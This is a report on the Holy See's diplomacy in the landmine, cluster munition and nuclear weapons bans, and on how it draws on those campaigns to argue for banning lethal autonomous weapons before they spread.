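# The Holy See's landmine and cluster munition diplomacy as a precedent for its call to ban autonomous weapons

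## The Holy See at disarmament talks and the weapons bans it joined

The Holy See is the central government of the Catholic Church, headed by the pope. It can sign treaties and exchange ambassadors as states do. The arms treaties it has joined include the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, the 2008 ban on cluster munitions (bombs and shells that scatter many smaller explosives) and the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons. Since 2013 its diplomats in Geneva have also asked states to ban autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. In UN documents, the lethal ones are called lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

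Holy See diplomats cite landmines and cluster munitions mainly as warnings, because states banned both only after the weapons had killed and maimed civilians for decades. The campaigns for those bans could also be a model for how to ban autonomous weapons. Governments and campaigners left a forum in which any one state could block a ban and wrote the treaties elsewhere.

### Legal status and missions

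The Holy See is distinct from Vatican City. The Holy See and Italy created Vatican City State in the 1929 Lateran Treaty, as a small territory from which the pope could govern the Church independently of Italy. The Holy See is far older, and Germelmann traces its legal personality to centuries of custom. *Our History*, a text by the Holy See's mission to the United Nations in New York, describes Vatican City as "almost a pedestal" for the larger authority. Governments keep diplomatic relations with the Holy See, which also represents Vatican City abroad.

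Lawyers disagree about the Holy See's legal status. Ryngaert (2012), in *The Legal Status of the Holy See*, argues that it is a legal person of its own kind, with rights that few other non-state bodies have. He does not consider it a state, because its remit is spiritual and worldwide and it can act without a territory. *The International Legal Status of the Vatican/Holy See Complex* (2015) is more sceptical and finds all the usual grounds for a status amounting to statehood inadequate. The dispute has made little difference to arms control, because the weapons bans are open to "all States" and the other parties accept the Holy See's signature as that of a state.

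The Holy See has been a permanent observer at the UN since 1964, by its own choice, to stay neutral in political disputes. The UN General Assembly resolution *The Status of the Holy See at the United Nations* (2004) allows it to speak in debates, reply and circulate documents, but not to vote in the Assembly or put forward candidates. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General*, which explains how the resolution applies, gives the Holy See the same rights as member states, including a vote, at UN conferences open to all states, which can include treaty conferences.

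Three offices do the diplomatic work. The Secretariat of State in the Vatican accredits the delegations, and its Secretary for Relations with States is in effect the foreign minister. The New York mission covers the General Assembly. The Geneva mission (the Permanent Observer Mission to the United Nations and other international organizations in Geneva) covers most talks on conventional weapons. The Secretariat of State led the delegation that signed the landmine ban, and the Geneva mission took over much of the later treaty work. The Geneva mission also handles the cluster munitions treaty, on which its current head spoke for the Holy See in September 2025 (Balestrero (2025), in *Statement of H.E. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero*), and presents most of the Holy See's case on autonomous weapons. The New York mission and the Secretariat of State chiefly handled the nuclear ban treaty.

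### Influence without an arsenal

The Holy See has no mines, cluster munitions or nuclear weapons, so it gives up nothing military when it signs a ban, and it cannot offer other states a concession in return for theirs. Its ratification still counts as much as any state's towards the number a treaty needs to enter into force.

The Holy See has an unusually wide diplomatic network, with full relations with 183 of the UN's 193 members by its Mission's count. Church organisations also work close to the victims of war. In *Week of September 17, 2017*, the Holy See Mission (2017) reported that the Holy See and the Catholic Church provided $200 million in humanitarian aid for Syrians in 2016–17, reaching more than 4.6 million people. That figure covers general relief rather than care for people injured by mines, but it gives some idea of how widely Church workers see the effects of weapons.

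The Holy See's moral standing is harder to measure. Powers quotes Rose Gottemoeller, then deputy secretary general of NATO, on the Vatican's "huge moral impact" on nuclear deterrence and disarmament, notable praise given that NATO relies on nuclear weapons. Yet this regard did not translate into NATO support for the nuclear ban treaty. The Netherlands, the only member to vote on it, voted against it.

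### Humanitarian disarmament and the CCW

Humanitarian disarmament is joint work by states and civil society to ban or limit weapons because of the harm they do to people. Older arms control dealt mostly with the balance of forces between rivals. Starting from harm to people changes who bears the burden of proof. *Cluster Munitions*, a teaching text from EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament eLearning, explains that once negotiators began from the premise that these weapons cause unacceptable harm, governments that wanted exceptions had to show that particular models were safe for civilians.

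The main UN forum for such weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980. It consists of a short general treaty and a set of protocols, each on one kind of weapon, and every state chooses which protocols to accept. Protocol IV, adopted in 1995, banned blinding lasers before any army fielded them.

The CCW's parties meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no party objects. Before they can negotiate new law, they must adopt a mandate that authorises talks on a legal text, not just discussion, and a single government can block it. If talks do start, the same government can refuse the final text or hold out until the others weaken it, even if it has no intention of joining the protocol. In November 2006 the parties failed to adopt a mandate to negotiate on cluster munitions, although 30 states had proposed one the month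 before. Norway then launched separate talks, the Oslo process.

Defenders of consensus argue that it keeps the major military powers in the negotiations, and that a rule matters most when the armies that own the weapon accept it. But consensus also limits the text to what those armies will accept.

### The landmine ban

The CCW's work on mines shows that drawback. In May 1996 the parties adopted a stricter version of their mine protocol. It required anti-personnel mines to be detectable, and it required armies either to fence and mark the areas they mined or to use mines that destroy themselves after a set time. It also covered civil wars, where mines did much of their damage. But states could put off some of the technical rules for nine years, and anti-personnel mines stayed legal.

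That October, Canada hosted a meeting of governments that favoured a full ban. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended the meeting by inviting them back to Ottawa to sign one by the end of the following year. Over the next months, the willing states wrote the text outside the CCW with the Red Cross and a coalition of campaign groups, so governments that opposed a ban could no longer block it. The text was finalised at a conference in Oslo on 18 September 1997, according to *Anti-Personnel Landmines*, a page by Cambodia's mine clearance agency, CMAC. The signing in Ottawa came fourteen months after Axworthy's invitation, which Maresca (2009) calls an "audacious challenge" in *A Global Ban on Landmines*.

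In a January 1997 speech to ambassadors, John Paul II asked for a binding treaty with control mechanisms. Little is known about what his diplomats then did in the negotiations. The Vatican Information Service's *Holy See to Sign Convention Banning Landmines* (1997) reports that the Holy See took part in all the preparatory meetings and names the six people it would send to Ottawa, but mentions no proposal or draft by the Holy See. The report is good evidence that the Holy See attended, but no evidence that it influenced the treaty's text.

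Archbishop Jean-Louis Tauran, the Secretary for Relations with States, signed the landmine ban for the Holy See on 4 December 1997. The Vatican Information Service reported his reasons in *Holy See Signs Ban on Land Mines, Offers $100,000 to Victims* (1997). Tauran said that most victims were civilians, among them children surprised at play, and that clearing mines would let displaced people return to their homes and jobs. He called the mines instruments for committing "crimes against humanity". He presented the signature as moral support for the treaty and as an invitation to hesitant governments to reconsider. The Holy See gave the $100,000 to the Red Cross.

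The Holy See ratified the treaty, usually called the Ottawa Convention, on 17 February 1998. The UK Parliament's *Land Mines* lists only thirteen ratifications by the end of that May, including the Holy See's. The convention entered into force on 1 March 1999.

The Holy See has no mined land to clear and no stocks to destroy, so its work in the treaty since then has consisted of argument and reporting. In a 1999 statement, it asked donors to make mine clearance a regular part of their development aid. It called the elimination of landmines a moral question as well as a political one. Martin (2002), in *Intervention by H.E. Msgr. Diarmuid Martin*, told a meeting of the parties in Geneva that victims need health care, education and training for the rest of their lives. Martin also praised the Ottawa process for fostering unique cooperation among governments, aid organisations, the military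 and civil society, and hoped for the same spirit towards states that had not joined.

Two years later, the Geneva mission recommended the Ottawa process to others. In *Intervention by H.E. Archbishop Silvano M. Tomasi*, Tomasi (2004) called the Ottawa Convention a pioneer whose originality "can be an example to follow". He credited collaboration between governments and civil society, and asked how often humanity had regretted "a belated assessment of humanitarian evidence". He thus also treated the landmine ban as a remedy that came late. He gave the speech nine years before the Holy See first spoke on autonomous weapons.

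The Holy See also kept working through the CCW. It is a party to the 1996 mine rules, and at a CCW session in August 2005 Tomasi called for a moratorium on the production and use of hidden weapons, especially anti-personnel mines, as Catholic News Agency (2005) reported. Under the Ottawa Convention, it files yearly transparency reports and regularly attends meetings, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*. A 2013 Vatican City law sets a minimum sentence of twenty years in prison for using anti-personnel mines or cluster munitions in an armed conflict. In 2025, when several European states began to leave the Ottawa Convention, the head of the Geneva mission again urged governments to ratify it (Independent Catholic News' *Holy See urges nations to ratify UN anti-landmine convention* (2025)).

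### The nuclear ban treaty

The campaign for a nuclear ban adopted the humanitarian approach. In 2013 and 2014 Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on what nuclear explosions do to people, and in late 2016 the UN General Assembly authorised negotiations. The Holy See released a study paper, "Nuclear Disarmament: Time for Abolition", at the last of the three conferences, in Vienna. Drew Christiansen, a Jesuit who took part as an adviser to its delegation, wrote the fullest account of its role in what followed.

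The nuclear ban negotiations opened in New York in March 2017 with a message from Pope Francis, which an official of the Secretariat of State read out. Francis asked how long a stability based on fear could last "when it actually increases fear" and damages trust between peoples (America, 2017). In *The Vatican and the Ban Treaty*, Christiansen (2018) lists what stood out in the Vatican's participation: the humanitarian focus, the ban's place among other nuclear treaties, the role of the International Atomic Energy Agency, appeals to ethics in the text, and the language of peace. The Holy See took an active part, but Costa Rica presided, and Christiansen credits Latin American and South African ambassadors with getting the talks past their impasses.

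On 7 July 2017 the conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to one, with one abstention. The Netherlands cast the only vote against, which would have blocked the treaty under a consensus rule. The Holy See voted in favour, and Christiansen (2017), in *In Its First-ever U.N. Vote, the Holy See Says ‘No’*, describes this as its first vote at the UN. In 2004 the UN had already recognised its right to vote at conferences open to all states. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part. Msgr. Simon Kassas, who led the Holy See's delegation that day, told the conference that none of them would disarm without assurance that it would not then face stronger conventional forces.

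The nuclear ban treaty, formally the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, opened for signature on 20 September 2017. Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Secretary for Relations with States, signed it for the Holy See that day and handed over the ratification at the same ceremony. The Holy See Press Office's *Signing and ratification by the Holy See* (2017) confirms both acts and adds that he also signed for Vatican City State. The Holy See was among the first to ratify the treaty, which entered into force on 22 January 2021, after the fiftieth ratification.

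The Holy See's teaching on nuclear deterrence had changed considerably by this point. Deterrence depends on threatening to answer an attack with nuclear weapons, and so on being ready to use them. In 1982 John Paul II told the UN that deterrence could still be morally acceptable as a step towards disarmament, but not as an end in itself. Christiansen, in *The Church Says ‘No’ to Nuclear Weapons*, describes how this conditional acceptance gave way to rejection in the 2000s, after the Church came to see deterrence as an excuse for keeping the weapons. The Holy See's diplomats stress continuity. In a statement that *America* magazine published, they said the Holy See had questioned the ethics of deterrence ever since John XXIII's 1963 encyclical *Pacem in Terris*. The two accounts can both be true, because the Church could question deterrence while tolerating it for a time, but the diplomats'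 account omits that the Church once tolerated it.

Francis ended it in November 2017, seven weeks after the ratification, at a Vatican conference on disarmament. He condemned the threat to use nuclear weapons and "their very possession". He was the first pope to do so explicitly, as Powers (2018) notes in *Papal Condemnation of Nuclear Deterrence and What Is Next*. Speakers at the conference discussed parallels with the landmine and cluster munition campaigns, according to the Berkley Center's *Reflections on the Vatican Conference on Nuclear Disarmament*.

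The Holy See first made statements on autonomous weapons in 2013, four years before the nuclear talks, so the nuclear ban treaty may have reinforced its position on those weapons but could not have prompted it. Its diplomats have since linked the two subjects. At a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in May 2026, the Holy See (2026) called on all remaining states to join the nuclear ban treaty and warned that handing decisions over nuclear weapons to automated systems "raises profound ethical and security concerns".

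In each of the three bans, the Holy See was part of a large majority that did not include the states with the strongest armies. The encyclopedia article *Ottawa Treaty* lists five main absentees from the landmine ban, and EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament eLearning names the same five for the cluster munitions ban.

| Treaty | Signed | Ratified | Holy See's role | Major military powers outside |
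|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa Convention (landmines) | 4 December 1997 | 17 February 1998 | Attended all preparatory meetings; early ratifier | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 3 December 2008 | 3 December 2008 | Member of the core group, the seven states that steered the talks | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan |
| Nuclear ban treaty | 20 September 2017 | 20 September 2017 | Took part in the talks and voted for the text; among the first to ratify | All nine nuclear-armed states: United States, Russia, China, France, United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea |

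## The cluster munitions campaign and the test of a treaty without the major powers

The Holy See did more for the ban on cluster munitions than for the bans on landmines and nuclear weapons. Its documents from 2006 to 2008 show that it first asked for a moratorium, then for a mandate to negotiate within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). When the CCW's parties could not agree on a mandate, the Holy See helped move the talks outside the convention, and it ratified the resulting treaty on the day it opened for signature.

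### Why unexploded submunitions kill after a war

The 2008 convention defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. Artillery, rockets or aircraft deliver the container, which usually opens in the air and scatters the submunitions, or bomblets, over a wide area. The M26 rocket, for example, holds 644, according to Human Rights Watch and Landmine Action's *Banning Cluster Munitions* (2009). In a town, such an attack hits civilians as well as soldiers.

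Many bomblets fail to explode when they land. These duds stay live for years and, like landmines, can go off when someone disturbs them. Fihn and Harrison, who followed the CCW for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, give a failure rate of 25 per cent in *WILPF report from the 2006 Review Conference* (2006) and note that the bomblets' bright colours and odd shapes often attract children. At that rate, a single M26 would leave about 160 duds.

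### A moratorium until there is a treaty

In *Intervention of the Holy See at the XIV Session*, Tomasi (2006), then head of the Holy See's Geneva mission, presented its position to a CCW expert group on 19 June. He said that armies had used cluster munitions for about sixty years and that the harm needed no further proof. He counted the victims "by the million" but gave no source. He added that contaminated land stayed closed to displaced people and residents for years after a war.

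He repeated an earlier appeal for a moratorium on use until states had concluded an agreement, arguing that consensus might take time but present and future victims could not wait. In 2005 the Holy See had asked for a similar halt to hidden weapons such as mines, and it has since asked for one on autonomous weapons. Such a moratorium is voluntary, and the war between Israel and Hezbollah that began about three weeks later showed how little it could do alone. Israel fired millions of submunitions into Lebanon, and many landed in populated areas and failed to explode. The Holy See renewed its appeal that September.

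Tomasi also criticised CCW diplomats' frequent talk of a balance between military and humanitarian needs, warning that this "must not become an excuse for preserving the status quo". Pakistan used the argument in this way five months later, when talks on anti-vehicle mines failed and it blamed a lack of attention to balancing military interests against humanitarian concerns.

Tomasi drew lessons about procedure from the Ottawa Convention. He described a pragmatic, less formal approach aimed at results, in which states, the UN and campaign groups worked together. In June 2006 he still preferred to work through the CCW and wanted to bring that approach into it. He called the CCW's existing mandate on the subject "truly minimal" and asked for a specific one that would lead to a legally binding text.

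### The request for a mandate inside the CCW

Four months later the Holy See put that request in writing with Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden. Their one-sentence proposal to the CCW's review conference (CCW/CONF.III/WP.1, 25 October 2006) would have set up a group of government experts, open to all parties, to negotiate a binding instrument on the humanitarian concerns that cluster munitions raise. It did not specify whether the instrument would ban the weapon or only restrict it.

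Counts of the proposal's supporters differ slightly. *Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-Binding Instrument* (2006), Human Rights Watch's reprint of the document, lists 26 states, including the six sponsors. Fihn and Harrison give 27, and other counts reach 30. Many of the supporters were European, including Germany and Italy.

With three days left, two weaker proposals appeared. The European Union suggested a group of experts that would only make recommendations, although 17 of the 27 states backing the stronger text were EU members. The United Kingdom proposed a single expert meeting on how existing law applied to explosive remnants of war, with a particular focus on cluster munitions. The United States called the British text the only one it "could live with", and China, India, Japan, Australia and Russia also supported it.

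The conference adopted the British proposal on its last day, 17 November, because no other text had consensus. Mexico thought the proposal inadequate but declined to block it, remarking that other delegations did block consensus. The consensus rule therefore favoured the side more willing to use its veto. Over the two weeks, however, the United States moved from saying that it saw no reason to work on cluster munitions to acknowledging the humanitarian concern.

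### From Geneva to Dublin

The Holy See and 24 other states responded with a joint declaration (reproduced in Human Rights Watch's *Declaration on Cluster Munitions*, 2006) on what an agreement should contain. They asked for a ban on using cluster munitions where civilians are concentrated. They also wanted to prohibit cluster munitions that pose serious humanitarian hazards, "for example" because they are unreliable or inaccurate, and to destroy stocks of them. That wording could have allowed governments to keep models they considered reliable, so the Holy See was not yet publicly committed to the broader ban that followed.

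In its closing statement, Norway announced a conference in Oslo to start work on a treaty. The same day, Tomasi (2006), in *Intervention of the Holy See at the III Review Conference*, regretted the weak mandate, called it "understandable and worthwhile" to encourage additional initiatives towards an agreement, and said the Holy See was ready to cooperate. He did not name Norway, but hardly any other delegation offered even this much support. Mexico talked of taking the issue outside the CCW. According to Fihn and Harrison, the other backers of the six-state proposal did not mention the Norwegian plan, and some repeated their call for a protocol inside the CCW. The United States objected that a separate process would undermine the convention.

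A core group of Norway, Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru steered the separate talks. Five of them had sponsored the failed CCW proposal. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie 2009), a history for the UN's disarmament research institute, follows the talks through conferences in Oslo, Lima, Vienna and Wellington to the final negotiations in Dublin. In Oslo in February 2007, governments committed to concluding a treaty in 2008. Those that wanted to negotiate in Dublin in May 2008 first endorsed the Wellington declaration, which made the draft text the basis for the talks.

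The Holy See attended all five conferences. Its best-documented contribution came in Lima in May 2007, where some governments wanted to exempt weapons with low failure rates. The Holy See replied that armies did not achieve rates of 1 or 2 per cent in battle and that even 1 per cent "means many innocent victims". At that rate, every million bomblets fired would leave 10,000 duds. The Holy See also asked governments not to accept "dogmatic affirmations about the legitimacy of cluster munitions".

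The final treaty exempts munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. A low failure rate alone is not enough for an exemption. By allowing this exemption, the negotiators accepted some submunitions that find their own targets.

It is hard to establish how much of this was the Holy See's doing. Pope Benedict XVI called for a ban on the eve of the Dublin talks. Afterwards Tomasi told Vatican Radio that his delegation had played a "key" role as a bridge between groups of states. Human Rights Watch and Landmine Action also say the Holy See played a leading role. But Tomasi was judging his own work, and the two organisations co-chaired the campaign that had worked beside him. In their account of the conferences, they record the Holy See's arguments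 and its place in the core group but do not credit it with any article of the treaty. It is fair to conclude that the Holy See helped to organise the talks and argued against a major loophole, but its effect on the wording remains unproven.

The Holy See also stayed in the CCW, where states continued to negotiate a cluster munitions protocol during 2008. It welcomed the presence of the major producers and users there. That November it joined 25 other states in rejecting the draft protocol as a step back from the new convention.

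### Ratification on the day of signing

Archbishop Dominique Mamberti, then Secretary for Relations with States, represented the Holy See at the signing in Oslo on 3 December 2008. The Holy See was one of four states to sign and ratify that day. Mamberti (2008) said in *Intervention by the Holy See at the Oslo Conference* that it acted quickly to send a "strong political signal" that expressed closeness to the victims and called on other countries, especially producers, exporters and potential users, to join.

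In his speech, he also gave the Holy See's explanation of why the process worked: a small group of countries with strong convictions, the inclusion of everyone concerned, clear goals with a reasonable timetable, and above all a focus on the human person. He said that talks centred on technology or the balance of power risk going on without end or failing to reach consensus. He did not list military support from the strongest states among his conditions for success.

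The Holy See's *Declaration Attached to the Instrument of Ratification* bears the date 21 November, so the same-day ratification was planned well before the ceremony. The declaration makes five points about how the Holy See reads the treaty:

- Help for victims must respect the right to life from conception to natural death.
- Governments that coordinate this help must respect the diversity of non-governmental organisations.
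- The Holy See understands the word "gender" as it did at the 1995 UN women's conference in Beijing.
- States that used or abandoned cluster munitions before the treaty took effect have a moral responsibility, which they should honour through cooperation and assistance.
- Joint military operations with states outside the treaty do not suspend its obligations.

Article 21 allows parties to carry out joint operations with non-parties that might use cluster munitions. Mamberti said that several partners had needed the provision. The Holy See read it to mean that a party's soldiers must never do what the treaty forbids, and that joint operations should be used to promote the treaty's standards. He conceded that parties would not be legally responsible if they tried to persuade an ally and failed. The absence of major military powers had therefore already affected the text by the time it was signed.

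### The record since 2008

The major producers and users did not take up Mamberti's appeal. By September 2026 the convention had 112 parties, and 12 more states had signed but not ratified it. Human Rights Watch (2026) names Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as users between mid-2025 and mid-2026, all of them outside the treaty. Iran repeatedly fired cluster munitions into Israel in 2026, and Thailand used them against Cambodia during a border conflict in 2025. The United States and Türkiye have disclosed plans to send more to Ukraine, where both sides use them.

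Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, at least 927 of them in Ukraine, according to Mines Action Canada's (2026) summary of the Cluster Munition Coalition's yearly report. Civilians made up 87 per cent of the casualties. Humanity & Inclusion (2026), a charity that helped to found the campaign, reports that the total was the second highest since the coalition's monitoring began. MAG (2026), a mine clearance organisation, reports a rise of nearly 240 per cent on the previous year. The real toll is probably higher, since many casualties go unreported.

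Supporters of the ban can point to the conduct of its members. The coalition has found no confirmed case of a state using, producing or transferring cluster munitions after joining the convention. Forty-two parties have destroyed all their declared stocks, a total of 1.49 million munitions and 179 million submunitions. If armies had fired all those submunitions, a failure rate of 1 per cent would have left about 1.8 million duds. Some states that gave up the weapon had capable armies. France withdrew a cluster shell from service in connection with signing the convention, and Germany expected to spend about €40 million on destroying its stocks.

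In 2025, attacks caused 946 cluster munition casualties and older remnants caused 117. Nearly nine in ten casualties occurred in Ukraine, in a war between two states outside the treaty. Although the ban did not restrain those armies, the figures do not show that it failed among its members. But the members' clean record overstates the treaty's effect, because states with little need for a weapon are the most likely to renounce it, and many would not have used it anyway.

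Campaigners also expect a ban to stigmatise the weapon, so that even governments outside it hesitate. The evidence for that is mixed at best. The convention's review conference in Vientiane in September 2026 condemned any use by anyone, according to a Cambodian official cited in Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026). Israel, which is not a member, seemed to show restraint in 2020 when it announced that its last known manufacturer had stopped making cluster munitions, but it has since resumed production under a three-year contract with the US Department of Defense. There are signs of recent production in eight other countries, including China, Russia, India, Poland and South Korea. If the ban did create a stigma, it was not enough to prevent this production once governments wanted the weapons again.

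Independent Catholic News credits the older Ottawa Convention on landmines with destroying more than 40 million stockpiled mines and greatly reducing casualties, but casualties have since risen. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Myanmar, where the army and its opponents both lay mines, had 1,891 casualties. Syria had 1,602, up by more than half, as civilians returned home after the Assad government fell, according to Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Clearance therefore matters even where fighting has stopped. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports that clearance teams destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines and cleared 163 square kilometres in 2025.

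### The withdrawals and the Holy See's response

Since 2025 several governments have gone back on their commitments, which is a more serious problem for the treaties than the absence of states that never joined. The Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) reports that Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munitions ban, which took effect in March 2025, was the first by any state from a humanitarian disarmament convention. Lithuania had supported the six-state proposal in 2006 and signed the declaration that followed.

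Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the Ottawa Convention. Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026 (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). The five governments cited a growing military threat from Russia (The Financial Express, 2025). Ukraine, a party to the landmine ban, announced in July 2025 that it would suspend its obligations until the war ended. Human Rights Watch (2025) considers this unlawful because the treaty's prohibitions also apply during armed conflict.

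All five states that left border Russia, which never joined either ban and has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine. Their departure points to a weakness in treaties made without the major powers. A state can give up a weapon fairly easily while it feels safe, but it may reconsider if it feels threatened by a heavily armed neighbour outside the treaty. The departures have so far been confined to one region, however. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) counted 166 countries bound by the landmine ban late that year, while the withdrawals were still under way, including two that had joined in 2025.

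The Holy See first responded on 20 June 2025, before the landmine withdrawals took effect. Balestrero told a meeting of the Ottawa Convention's parties that the Holy See was "deeply concerned" about the planned withdrawals. He called disarmament treaties moral commitments to future generations as well as legal obligations, and said that respecting them was "not a form of weakness". He also quoted from an appeal by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who had urged governments in *Statement by the Secretary-General* to immediately halt any steps towards withdrawal.

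In September 2025, six months after Lithuania left the cluster munitions ban, Balestrero addressed the treaty's parties without mentioning Lithuania. He reminded them that Article 21 legally obliges them to encourage others to join, and he quoted the Holy See's 2008 declaration. He also came closer to addressing the security argument than he had in June. He said that states may defend themselves, but that this right is not absolute and they must limit their arms to what legitimate defence strictly requires. The governments that left the landmine ban would reply that mines meet that test because they border Russia.

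The Holy See's language became firmer over the following year. In New York in October 2025, the Holy See (2025) called the landmine withdrawals "of grave concern", arguing that weapons anyone can set off by accident are incompatible with humanity and international law. On 14 September 2026, Balestrero told the Vientiane conference that the Holy See "deplores" the continued production, transfer and use of cluster munitions, as quoted in Catholic Culture's *Holy See deplores continued production, use of cluster munitions*. The following month Archbishop Christophe-Zakhia El-Kassis, its permanent observer in New York, said the withdrawals from both treaties "threaten decades of progress in humanitarian disarmament", according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See ‘deeply concerned’ by withdrawals from international weapons treaties*. None of the governments that withdrew has reversed its decision.

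## The argument from earlier bans for prohibiting autonomous weapons in advance

The Holy See's Geneva mission brought the history of weapons bans into its case on autonomous weapons in May 2014, at the CCW's first expert meeting on the subject. De La Rochefoucauld and Saldi, in *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*, reprint four of its texts: a speech by Archbishop Silvano Tomasi on 13 May 2014, one by his successor, Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, on 11 April 2016, and longer papers from April 2015 and April 2016. No single text contains the whole historical argument. Pieced together, it runs as follows:

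1. States usually ban or control a weapon only after it has caused a disaster.
2. The delay costs many lives.
3. States can act earlier, as they did with blinding lasers.
4. Autonomous weapons threaten comparable harm.
5. There is still time to stop them.

If all this is true, states should ban autonomous weapons now and not wait for victims.

Jurkovič told the CCW's parties in 2016 that controls on weapons had mostly come "after grave human tragedies". He cited nuclear weapons, chemical weapons, cluster munitions and landmines as examples, and warned that the human costs "are exorbitant when responses come late". Two years earlier, Tomasi had cited Protocol IV, which bans blinding lasers, as a model of acting before a technology spreads.

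The mission's appeals to the CCW fit that reading. Jurkovič ended his 2016 speech by asking the CCW to prohibit autonomous weapons "like it did in the past concerning other types of weapons". He repeated the request almost word for word on 22 November 2018, according to Catholic News Agency's *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots* (2018). He did not name the other weapons, but he most likely meant those banned by Protocol IV. He can hardly have meant landmines or cluster munitions, because states wrote both bans outside the CCW.

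### Victims and the cost of delay

Jurkovič's history is accurate for the weapons he named, but if governments nearly always wait for victims, a campaign that has none to show is likely to fail. In 2006 Tomasi told the CCW that sixty years of cluster munition use had made further proof unnecessary. He had no such record for autonomous weapons in 2014, and appealed instead to the principle of precaution.

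When the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) campaigned against blinding lasers, it had no laser victims to show, so it used photographs of soldiers whom poison gas had blinded in the First World War. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a November 2015 memorandum to CCW delegates, describes these pictures as particularly effective. Campaigners against autonomous weapons would find this hard to copy, because an autonomous weapon can kill with an ordinary bullet or bomb, and a photograph of the victim would not show whether a person had decided to fire.

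The harm from delay is real but hard to calculate. LiCAS News cites a UN Development Programme estimate that mines and other explosive ordnance kill or injure one person every hour, or almost 8,800 people a year. An earlier ban would have spared some of them, but many live where the armed forces or rebels never accepted the ban. In *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, Goose, a director at Human Rights Watch, told delegates in April 2015 that the landmine and cluster munition treaties had saved hundreds of thousands of lives, but he gave no calculation. Jurkovič's point would hold even if the figure were much lower, since even a partial ban leaves fewer mines in the ground if it comes sooner.

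### Blinding lasers as a precedent

Protocol IV also had little support at first. Sweden twice proposed a ban on anti-personnel lasers in 1988, without success, according to a legal analysis in the ICRC's online casebook. The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. By 1995 it was warning that the weapons would cost no more than an ordinary rifle and that manufacturers were about to export them on a large scale. The CCW's parties agreed on the text that October, and the protocol entered into force in July 1998.

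Self-interest helped persuade them. Human Rights Watch recounts that the ICRC's experts predicted in 1991 that the advanced countries would have these lasers to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. Militaries could therefore conclude that they would be safer if nobody had the weapon. Tomasi argued similarly in 2014 that new weapons "from crossbows to drones" had given their inventors only a temporary advantage, and that others would copy autonomous weapons once the larger states had built them.

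Mines Action Canada and Human Rights Watch both wrote papers in 2015 on the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent. Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, reported that a memorandum by Mines Action Canada was circulating among delegates in Geneva. The Holy See's diplomats also used the example but gave it much less space than the campaigners did, and Tomasi mentioned it in one sentence.

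The most detailed criticism came from the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whose *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015) combined two historical studies into a list of twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. The conditions include an ineffective weapon, another way for armies to do the same job, a clear and narrow ban, and violations that others can detect. Blinding lasers met many of these conditions. Protocol IV covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so armies knew exactly what they were giving up, and they lost little because they could still use lasers to aim weapons or to dazzle an enemy temporarily.

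Crootof found that only one of the twelve conditions, the engagement of civil society, was clearly met for autonomous weapons. Armies have strong reasons to want these weapons because they can react faster than people and work where people would die. It is also hard for an outsider to tell whether a weapon attacked on its own.

Human Rights Watch had conceded that autonomous weapons might transform warfare and that blinding lasers would not have, but argued that this difference made a ban more urgent. That is a good answer to someone who doubts the need for a ban, but Crootof asked whether states would agree to one, and armies will be reluctant to give up a weapon that could transform warfare.

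Goose gave a better reply, recalling that military lawyers had called the landmine and cluster munition bans "unnecessary and unachievable". He said that early opposition to the laser ban had been much stronger than opposition to a ban on autonomous weapons was in 2015, and he expected countries to agree on a comprehensive ban within a few years. More than eleven years later there is no treaty, which supports Crootof's more cautious forecast.

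Protocol IV forbids lasers designed to blind but permits lasers that burn people to death. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* uses this odd result to question bans on particular technologies. A ban on one kind of autonomous weapon could likewise leave something worse legal. Protocol IV also leaves open whether states would ban a weapon they value before using it. Still, it shows that they have banned a weapon in advance, which is all Tomasi's sentence required.

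### Comparable harm from a weapon that is hard to define

In its 2015 paper, the mission argued that autonomous weapons would cause harm before, during and after a war. Cheap robots would make governments more willing to start wars, because their own soldiers would not die. In cities, the machines would have difficulty telling fighters from civilians. After the war, a defeated population living under armed robots would have little reason to trust the victor. Both this paper and the 2016 one also warned of hacking, terrorists obtaining robots, and an arms race.

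These are forecasts, and Crootof disputes some of them, arguing that armies can use autonomous weapons in ways that distinguish soldiers from civilians and that the weapons need not cause worse injuries than others. Some supporters of the weapons go further and argue that machines would commit fewer atrocities because they feel no fear or desire for revenge. The mission replied that a well-trained soldier with a sense of human values can make war less barbaric. This reply compares the machine with a good soldier, but civilian casualties depend on how all soldiers behave, including frightened and vengeful ones.

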